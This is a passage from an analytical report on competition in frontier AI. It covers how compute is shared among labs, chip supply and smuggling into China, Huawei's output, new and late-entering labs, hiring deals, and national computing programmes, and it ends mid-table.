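share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and about 80% within five. It would pass 100% soon after that, so the labs' growth must slow at some point. If all five labs in the table grew this fast from their 38%, their share would reach 100% in a little over three years.

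The result is very sensitive to the two growth rates:

| Labs' compute multiplies each year by | World's compute multiplies each year by | Time to go from 20% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2.4 years |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.8 years |
| 3 | 3 | Never |

Newer data support slower growth in both the world's total computing power and OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total stock will eventually fall to the same rate. In November, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling each year while Anthropic's was quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

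How much compute the labs' spending buys depends on prices. If the world's total compute triples in 2026 and a dollar buys as much compute as before, OpenAI's share stays at 11% and Anthropic's rises from 7% to 10%, for a combined 21%. Chips have usually become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would raise the combined share to 27%. But chip rental prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026, so 21% may be closer.

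Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI faster than the two labs' combined share has grown. In 2025 it spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026.

### Limits on memory and money

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than processors, were the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025. Memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. When memory is scarce, a lab can expand its computing power faster than the world total grows only by outbidding other buyers.

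Google's chips have given labs an alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. That is about a third of what Epoch AI estimates Nvidia makes in an average quarter of 2026, so Nvidia looks less dominant than Akimitsu's 86% figure implied. TPUs need the same kinds of memory and packaging as Nvidia's chips, so they don't remove the bottleneck.

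Money could also run short. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, so the 1.9 GW that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion to build. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. By then the whole industry was spending close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world economy.

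Once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, they can quadruple theirs only if the world's total also quadruples. Epoch AI calculates that this would require capital spending to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would become more than $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

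Lenders have so far been willing to help finance AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the data centres that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors arranged much of that debt before Anthropic's sales rose sharply.

Anthropic now has far larger obligations. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company's November filing lists more than $895 billion of planned spending, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. Most of its customers pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract. Compute costs already took 58% of its revenue in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). If customers left or prices fell sharply, Anthropic could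 owe years of payments for chips it no longer needed.

### Why SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to a rival

Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of the newer Colossus 2 from SpaceX. SpaceX had taken over xAI, so it also makes Grok, a competitor to Claude. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing cited in Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year to Keep Claude Alive*. *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* reports that the contract runs until May 2029 and could be worth $45 billion, but that either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice.

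Demand for Anthropic's coding and office products had outgrown its compute, and SpaceX evidently expected to earn more from renting chips to Anthropic than from using them itself. As a hypothetical example, if a chip would earn $2 an hour running Grok and $6 an hour running Claude, any rent between those figures would leave both companies better off. In October SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to the AI business.

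Anthropic may have paid a high price. Its payment covers Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If it were all for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100e per hour, so the true price is lower. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or roughly $2 per H100e per hour if its stock of chips grew steadily over the year. Anthropic would need more than 500,000 H100e at Colossus 2 to match that price.

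Moving 300,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures raises the HHI among the five labs by about 140 points, to 2,360. American regulators would presume that a merger with that effect was illegal. The HHI for ownership doesn't change, so it doesn't reflect compute moving from a lab with weaker sales to one with stronger sales.

The rental is weaker evidence that SpaceX has given up on the frontier. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the newer site at 1,475,000 H100e in late November, more than twice what xAI used a year earlier. The site is the world's largest AI data centre, and smaller companies can evidently still use it, since its users include the coding-tool maker Cursor and the start-up lab Reflection as well as Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

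### Can a lab that rents stay independent?

Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any single supplier of computing power. 龙 reports that the company signed agreements for at least 14.8 GW in the eleven months to September 2026, with suppliers that include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and the smaller cloud companies Lambda and Nscale. Anthropic has also ordered chips directly and is building its own data centres with the start-up Fluidstack. OpenAI uses a similar range of suppliers and aims for 30 GW by 2030.

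Still, Amazon and Google account for 11 of Anthropic's 14.8 GW. Both have invested in the company, and Google competes with it directly. Anthropic could probably survive losing SpaceX as a supplier, though replacing 300,000 H100e within 90 days would be hard in a tight market. Losing Google or Amazon would be far more serious. Anthropic is protected because they would also lose a great deal. Parekh values its agreements with their cloud divisions at about $110 billion each.

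OpenAI and Anthropic have so far built frontier models on rented computing power. But if chips grew scarcer, a supplier with a strong model of its own might rent out fewer of them to keep more for its own lab.

### Most of the chips are in the United States

About 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's figure includes the chips it makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%, which includes any clusters their governments have paid for.

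The method relies on customs records, which can reveal where advanced AI chips go after packaging because companies in Taiwan package nearly all of them. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that China had 15% of the computing power in large clusters as of May 2025. It used a different method, so the difference between the estimates doesn't prove that China's share has fallen.

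Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 GW of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026. China's capacity is thus over 40% of the American total, but its AI compute is only about 14% of America's. The comparison is rough because the capacity figures cover data centres of every kind, but the gap is large enough to suggest that chips, rather than buildings, are China's main constraint.

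A chip's user may be based in a different country from the chip. American cloud companies have data centres abroad, and current US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power in other countries. Chinese developers may therefore have access to more computing power than a count of the chips in China would suggest.

### Legal and smuggled chips in China

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the new rules. China bought almost $18 billion worth, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the US government began requiring a licence to export it in April 2025. The US government relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

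Each new restriction made smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods:

- Court cases and press investigations allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI marks this down, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up for smuggling that nobody has detected, which gives about 530,000.
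- Journalists have found dozens of dealers selling banned chips inside China. Multiplying the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, and adding chips that bypass dealers, gives about 700,000.

The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling investigators find. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, but it allows for 10% to 80%, and a 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate. Two cases make up most of the alleged total, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed.

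An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached a median of 452,000 H100e. The two estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, because both draw on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security. Trade records provide more independent support. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

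Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and its own production by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips bring the total to roughly 1.9 million and make up about a third of it. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. China's developers shared their country's total with every other Chinese user, yet the best of them stayed within months of the American frontier. This is good evidence for Goldstein and Salib's claim that following the frontier is cheap.

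### Huawei makes under 4% of Nvidia's output

China's main hope of replacing foreign chips is Huawei, which makes about 80% of the country's home-grown AI compute. Epoch AI compares its expected production in 2026 with Nvidia's:

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total compute | 0.88 million H100e | 23 million H100e | 26 times |

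Huawei's chips are weaker mainly because export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. Its manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei makes fewer chips mainly because it is short of memory. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before a December 2024 ban or that smugglers brought in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

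If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia's advantage in 2026 would be much larger. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

By 2028, Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to have cut the memory gap to 11 times. Over the same period Nvidia's chips should improve faster than Huawei's, so that Nvidia gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte:

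11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei would then make about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China produces would raise that to only about 11%. In an optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

Huawei can narrow the gap with Nvidia somewhat by linking its chips into larger systems. Its CloudMatrix connects 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Huawei's output also compares better when measured by memory speed, at about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028. But its software is less mature. Epoch AI says DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

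A shortage of chips in China has also kept Huawei from becoming an alternative supplier for other countries. In September it shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded what it could make, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). Even DeepSeek may have to wait for a large order of Huawei chips because of component shortages, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

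### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China by AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks it by satellite. Analysts look for finished buildings, water vapour above the cooling towers and blurred colours where fans are turning. They estimate the site's computing power from its cooling capacity and what Huawei has disclosed about its chips. By these estimates, it grew from the equivalent of 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and should reach 141,000 in early 2028.

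*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has since grown, and on Epoch AI's late-November estimate the figure is closer to 5.5%. Horinger's chips and servers draw about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, roughly twice what OpenAI's data centres did at the end of 2025. China has plenty of electricity, so this higher power use is a smaller handicap there than it would be in the United States.

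A larger Chinese site may exist. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reports that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that runs only on Chinese chips, and has switched part of it on. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt would power about 480,000 H100e, more than half of what Huawei will make in 2026, so the site probably has far fewer working chips than its size suggests.

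American export licences could increase China's computing power faster than Huawei can. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Institute for Progress explains that before granting a licence, officials must assess whether the order would divert chips from American customers, and refuse the licence if it would. Because memory is so scarce, American labs could plausibly argue that almost any large order would do so.

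## New labs, late entrants and labs that left the frontier

At least five AI labs founded in 2024 or 2025 have each raised about $1 billion or more. Two of them, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, have released general-purpose models, but neither has come close to matching the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Entrants with a rich parent or backer have done better. Amazon's newest model scores higher than both start-ups' models on most tests, and Elon Musk's xAI ranked second on the Arena leaderboard as recently as March 2026.

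### Five new labs

The last two rows of this table date from the spring of 2026.

| Lab, founder and year | Money raised | Compute secured | Models released | Latest independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever, 2024 | About $7 billion | Nvidia systems for a tenfold increase within a year | None by late August 2026 | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati, 2025 | At least $2 billion | At least 1 GW of Nvidia systems agreed | Inkling (July 2026), Inkling 2 Small and Mini (November) | 31 on the Intelligence Index (leader: 65) |
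| Reflection AI, Misha Laskin, 2024 | At least $2 billion | Billion-dollar agreements | Beam (October 2026) | 49% on AutomationBench-AA (Claude Fable 5.2: 76%) |
| AMI Labs, Yann LeCun, 2025 | About $1 billion | – | None | None |
| Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver, 2025 | About $1 billion | – | None | None |

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and Murati its chief technology officer. LeCun led AI research at Meta, and Silver led the Google DeepMind team that built the Go program AlphaGo. The Intelligence Index combines nine tests, including AutomationBench-AA, that cover office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

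SSI's total comes from Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), which attributes about $5 billion of it to Nvidia. Thinking Machines raised its first $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Стаценко reported in November, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, that the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* gives a similar valuation but says only that the company wants at least $1 billion.

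### Why funding is a poor measure of entry

These sums are small next to what the leaders spend. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, all the money SSI has raised would last about nine weeks, and Thinking Machines' first $2 billion would last less than three weeks.

Yet the same sums are huge next to the cost of one good training run. Thinking Machines trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, and the model uses 41 billion of its parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to learn from the error:

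6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 7.7 million hours for this. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $15 million, or less than 1% of the company's first funding round. The figure excludes failed experiments, reinforcement learning and salaries, which probably cost far more. A lab with $2 billion could pay to train a model like Inkling many times over but couldn't keep up with Anthropic for a month, so you can't predict much about how good a lab's models will be from the fact that it has raised $2 billion.

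Valuations are even less informative. SSI had no revenue and no product when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, as 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) points out. An investor who thinks a company is very likely to fail could still reasonably value it at $40 billion today if they see a 2% chance of it one day being worth $2 trillion.

Some of the money also comes from suppliers. Globes expects SSI to repay Nvidia's investment by buying its processors. If SSI spent the whole $5 billion that way, Nvidia would in effect have swapped chips for shares. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) describes a similar deal between Nvidia and Thinking Machines, and notes that SSI had previously used mainly Google's chips. Nvidia therefore had a reason to invest even if it doubted that SSI would ever catch OpenAI.

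A released model is better evidence of entry because outsiders can test it and customers can buy it. However, judging entry by released models misses a lab that keeps a strong model private, and it may undervalue a new kind of model that does badly on tests designed for chatbots and coding agents.

### Labs trying to match the leaders

Thinking Machines' first model only just passed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, with about a fortieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) states that the model is not the strongest available, open or closed. Yet it was only three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one leaderboard for building web apps, which shows that a single test can be a misleading measure of a model's overall strength.

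Inkling also relies a good deal on Chinese labs' work. 董, in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, cites a Financial Times report that its design draws on DeepSeek's V3 and that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, refined it with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American labs accuse Chinese labs of the same practice, known as distillation. Open-weight models make entry cheaper because a newcomer can start from a published design instead of rediscovering it.

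The second generation was much better. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the new model 31 points, 18 more than a smaller model that Thinking Machines previewed in July. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning. The new model writes about four times as many tokens per task and costs nearly six times as much, at $1.18. This was far less than the $7.77 per task for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the same score. But by early December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 for $1.01, so a customer who wanted a good answer at a low price had little reason to choose Inkling 2 Small.

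Thinking Machines mostly targets a different customer. It sells Tinker, a service that companies use to adapt a model to their own data. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab promised to publish the model's weights after outside safety testing, and by 1 December Amazon was listing the model as open-weight.

Thinking Machines has also tried a less common design, the looped transformer, in its open-weights model Inkling 2 Mini. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), 12 of the model's 24 layers run three times for each token. Each token therefore passes through 48 layers, but the model stores only 24 and fits on a laptop. It scores 20 and costs $0.59 per task, a sixth of what an Alibaba model with the same score costs. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna scores 28 and costs $0.15 per task, but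 it can't be downloaded.

Reflection is building open-weight models for American customers who would otherwise use Chinese ones. It unveiled Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, on 5 October. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, identifies its target as a Chinese model from June, which was about four months old by then. By the time it published the weights, Reflection was stressing cost. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection trained Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens. If a model costs twice as much per token as a rival but needs a third as many tokens, each task costs a third less.

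Beam trails the best Chinese models on a common test of command-line work, according to the companies' own scores. But its success may not depend on quality. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Reflection already had deals with several US government agencies when it unveiled the model. An agency that won't use Chinese software has fewer models to choose from.

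### Labs betting on a different method

SSI, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are trying to avoid a race they would probably lose. Each thinks today's language models have a basic flaw, and that fixing it matters more than having the most chips.

Sutskever thinks today's models generalise much worse than people do, because they excel at the tasks they trained for but fail when the setting changes. He sees 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and thinks the field is now returning to research. LeCun wants AMI Labs to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves by predicting the important features of what will happen next rather than the next word. Silver wants Ineffable Intelligence's systems to learn by trial and error, with little or no human data.

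If one of them succeeds, the leaders' computing power might matter less, though a better method may still need a lot of compute. Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling up and that Nvidia's computers would let it do so. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected to have ten times as much compute within 12 months. The leaders could also copy a new method once it became public and run it on far more chips.

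In August, rumours spread that SSI had solved continual learning. An ordinary model's weights stop changing when training ends, so anything it reads later is lost when the conversation ends. Globes reports speculation that SSI's model can update its weights while it reads. The evidence was thin and consisted of an investor's statement that SSI would launch its first model by early the following week, and a researcher's post about a model from an unnamed company. SSI appears to have released nothing since. In October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) still described the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

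### Labs building for one field

A lab can also try to lead in a single field, as Skild AI does with models that control robots. Benaich, who invests in other robotics companies, describes a Skild model, S1, that watches a video of an unfamiliar task and then attempts it. S1 scored 66% on the company's own measure of success. A version given instructions in words scored 9%, although Skild trained it on the same data with the same compute.

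This slightly supports Gahntz's *Specialized Frontiers* scenario, because chatbot companies don't collect the kind of data that makes up Skild's 100,000 hours of training data. But Skild doesn't give banks or hospitals another supplier of general-purpose models. These labs affect the number of frontier developers only if their field turns out to be a route to general ability, or if general models fail to take over that field.

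### Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

These three large companies have the money and chips that start-ups lack, but none has caught up with the leaders.

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. Amazon (2026) compared it with twelve other models. The results below show how much the choice of test matters:

| Model | AutomationBench-AA (independent) | DeepSWE (public coding test) | Amazon's private coding test | Amazon's private test of very long tasks |
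|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76 | 75 | 79 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70 | 71 | 85 | 60 |
| Amazon Ergo | 70 | 74 | 65 | 21 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 46 | 67 | 51 | 6 |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | 50 | 57 | 28 | 1 |
| Reflection's Beam | 49 | 42 | 26 | 1 |

Ergo is one point behind Fable 5.2 on the public coding test but more than 50 points behind on the private test of very long tasks. Inkling 2 Small shows the same pattern, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in CAISI's tests. Amazon kept the private tasks out of Ergo's training data, but the tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, and the company chose which tests to publish. Ergo does less well in an outside ranking. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) places it fourth among open models for agent tasks and 32nd among all models.

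Ergo's main attraction is its price. It passed 65% of tasks on the private coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task, which implies about $14 for Opus 5.5. Adjusted for success rates, the cost per completed task was about $2.16 for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus 5.5. The saving is useful when failed attempts are easy to spot and repeat, but less so on very long tasks, where Ergo fails four times in five. Ergo was only about 10% cheaper than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open-weight model.

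Amazon can afford to give the weights away because it earns money by renting out the computers that run them. Having its own models also makes it somewhat less dependent on Anthropic, whose models it sells and in which it owns shares.

Meta fell behind in 2025, when its Llama 4 models disappointed developers. It rebuilt its research group at great expense and returned in April 2026 with a closed model, Muse Spark. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists Muse Spark 1.1 among the main releases of July. In November, Meta was one of three developers with a model that nobody else could match on both score and cost per task, so it was back at the frontier by the price-for-quality test. However, it had no model in the overall top ten in early December.

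Meta's open-weight model is much weaker. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American model of its kind when it released the model on 15 October. Inkling 2 Small overtook it within three weeks, and Ergo led both on coding by 1 December. The lead among American open-weight models is therefore highly contested, although all three trail Kimi K3.1 Pro on most of the tests in Amazon's comparison.

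Microsoft started later. Its contract with OpenAI restricted its own work on artificial general intelligence until the companies renegotiated the agreement in October 2025. In August 2025 Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, a language model that it trained on about 15,000 H100s, a small run for a company with one of the world's largest stocks of chips. Microsoft's products still rely heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

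### xAI's rise and change of business

xAI is the best evidence that a new lab could still reach the frontier after ChatGPT, and also that a lab can lose its place there quickly. Musk founded it in 2023. Grok 3 led Arena in February 2025, and a later model was eight points behind Anthropic's in March 2026.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Musk already controlled both companies, so the purchase did not itself remove a competitor. The lab, now called SpaceXAI, kept releasing models, including Grok 4.5 in July. But SpaceX also began renting out a large part of its computing power, mostly to Anthropic, so it now earns money when a rival's model succeeds. By October, Benaich no longer counted the lab among the leaders.

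It could return to the frontier, since SpaceX still owns the world's largest AI data centre. Start-ups that drop out of it rarely have comparable resources.

### Companies that chose to buy

Apple has more money than almost any other company and could have built a frontier lab. It trained its own models for years, mostly small ones that run on phones. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic spends on compute in nine days.

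Apple was never near the frontier, so its decision removes a possible entrant rather than an existing competitor. It also puts Google's technology on more than a billion devices. The deal may still help competition in the long run if Apple can switch suppliers when the contract ends, because a buyer of that size could support a second developer.

### How a hiring deal removes a competitor

In an ordinary acquisition, one company buys another's shares or assets, and the authorities can review the deal first. In a hiring deal, the larger company recruits the start-up's founders and most of its researchers, and pays to license the start-up's technology. The start-up passes much of that money on to its investors. It still exists, with its name and remaining staff, but it usually stops developing models that could challenge the larger company.

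Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024, reportedly for about $650 million, is the best-known example. Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that August, reportedly for $2.7 billion, and another with the coding company Windsurf in July 2025 for $2.4 billion. Character.AI had developed its own models, but after the deal it came to rely mostly on other companies' models.

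American law requires companies to notify regulators of large purchases of shares or assets. Hiring another company's employees is neither, and a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't count as an asset purchase. Meta used a variation of this approach in June 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive. But the British competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger it could review, and then cleared it.

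The Herfindahl-Hirschman index also misses most of the damage done when a market leader absorbs a start-up. If a leader with 30% of the market absorbs a start-up with 1%, the index rises by only 60 points, too little for American authorities to presume harm. If the start-up has no sales yet, the index doesn't change at all, even if the start-up would have become a serious rival.

A lab can survive losing many of its people. A third of Thinking Machines' team has left, some for Meta, according to Стаценко, but the company still released two models in November. SSI reportedly turned down an offer from Meta in 2025, then lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta. These losses slow a lab down, but hiring deals are more dangerous because the founders and core team leave together.

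### Entries and exits since January 2025

The count depends on how close to the leaders a developer has to be. Under a strict test, a developer enters when its best released model is nearly level with the leader's on a broad independent ranking, and exits when it no longer is. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were the established leaders at the start of 2025. Three others have met the test since:

| Developer | Entry | Position by early December 2026 |
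|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January 2025, with R1 | Outside the top ten on the Intelligence Index |
| xAI | February 2025, with Grok 3 | Outside the top ten |
| Moonshot AI | July 2026, with Kimi K3 | 18 points behind the leader |

Three developers therefore entered and three left, for a net change of zero. Meta is a borderline case, but counting it would add one entry, for its first Muse Spark, and one exit, for its absence from the top ten, so the net change would still be zero. The developers that left fell behind. None of them disappeared or merged with one of the three leaders, and any of them could qualify again with its next model.

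A looser test is whether a developer's best model matches what the leaders sold about seven months earlier. In Amazon's comparison, the model from that time is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on sale by late April 2026. Ergo beats it on all twelve benchmarks, Inkling 2 Small on six and Beam on only one. Outside China, this test adds one clear entrant, Amazon, and a marginal one, Thinking Machines. Meta also returned after falling behind in 2025, and xAI probably still qualifies. The net change is therefore one or two more developers, and both newcomers publish their models' weights.

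## National computing programmes

Governments can also try to bring in new suppliers by paying for computing power that local developers would otherwise rent from American cloud companies. By mid-2026, 67 countries besides the United States and China had backed at least one national AI project, and most of the projects were for computing. The machines now running are small compared with those the leading labs use, and one of the largest under construction, Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, is for OpenAI. So far these programmes have created more customers for American vendors than new suppliers of AI.

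### What counts as a sovereign AI project

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps an index of "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States and China. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a note on its methods, sets three conditions for including one:

- The government has to make a formal commitment, such as a law, contract or grant, and contribute something of value, such as money, land or computing time. Praise in a press release is not enough.
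- It has to treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, for the sake of security, the economy or culture.
- The project has to involve AI infrastructure, a model or a dataset on a meaningful scale. If the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset.

The project must also date from December 2022 or later, or have received new AI investment since then. An infrastructure project's chips must be in the country or region it serves, but a foreign company can own or run them. Model and data projects can use computers abroad. A project can therefore qualify as sovereign because of what the government wants from it, even if the government doesn't control the machines.

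CNAS's index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, counts 185 projects in data to June 2026, of which 59% are for infrastructure, 32% for models and 9% for data. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's creators writing as consensusdrift, put the total at 139 when the index launched in April. Not all of the increase of 46 is new activity, since governments started only 41 projects in the whole first half of 2026. But interest in computing is growing. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Infrastructure's share of new projects also rose, from 62% in the second half of 2025 to 80% in the first half of 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

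The number of projects is better evidence of how many governments want their own computing power than of how much they have. An addition of 112 AMD chips to a French supercomputer counts as one project, and so does a national data centre with thousands of chips. Forty per cent of the countries in the index have only one project.

Investment is much more concentrated. Ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed total, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. However, CNAS warns that these totals combine plans that governments have only signalled with signed contracts, approved budgets and actual spending. A country that announces $10 billion and spends nothing would rank above one that has spent $5 billion. The totals also omit projects without a published budget.

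Budgets can be a misleading guide to the size of national computing programmes. CNAS lists Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud at $3.54 billion, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or up to $885,000 per chip. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* implies a cost of about $75,000 per Blackwell chip, including the data centre, so 4,000 chips would cost about $300 million. Most of the $3.54 billion is probably for other things, because it equals the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi announced in January 2025 for its whole government digital strategy to 2027.

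### What governments have promised and installed

A national computing programme adds computing power only once its chips are installed, and it can produce a new AI developer only if that developer gets enough time on them. The table gives the latest figures for seven programmes. The figures for India and Britain date from 2025.

| Programme | Money promised | AI chips | Owner and operator | Chip supplier | Users |
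|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | €2.6 billion | About 24,000 in the largest, JUPITER | EU and national governments; supercomputing centres | Nvidia, for JUPITER | Researchers, public bodies and companies in participating countries |
| EU gigafactories | About €30 billion | None | Consortia led by industry | Not yet chosen | Public bodies and companies, including foreign ones |
| Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud | $3.54 billion | More than 4,000 | Abu Dhabi's government; Oracle | Nvidia | Government and regulated industries |
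| Stargate UAE | $30 billion | None confirmed | Probably G42; OpenAI and Oracle | Nvidia | OpenAI |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to $10 billion in one deal with AMD | – | Humain | Nvidia and AMD | Commercial customers, including xAI |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion | 38,000 on offer | Private cloud companies | Mostly Nvidia | Start-ups, researchers and public bodies |
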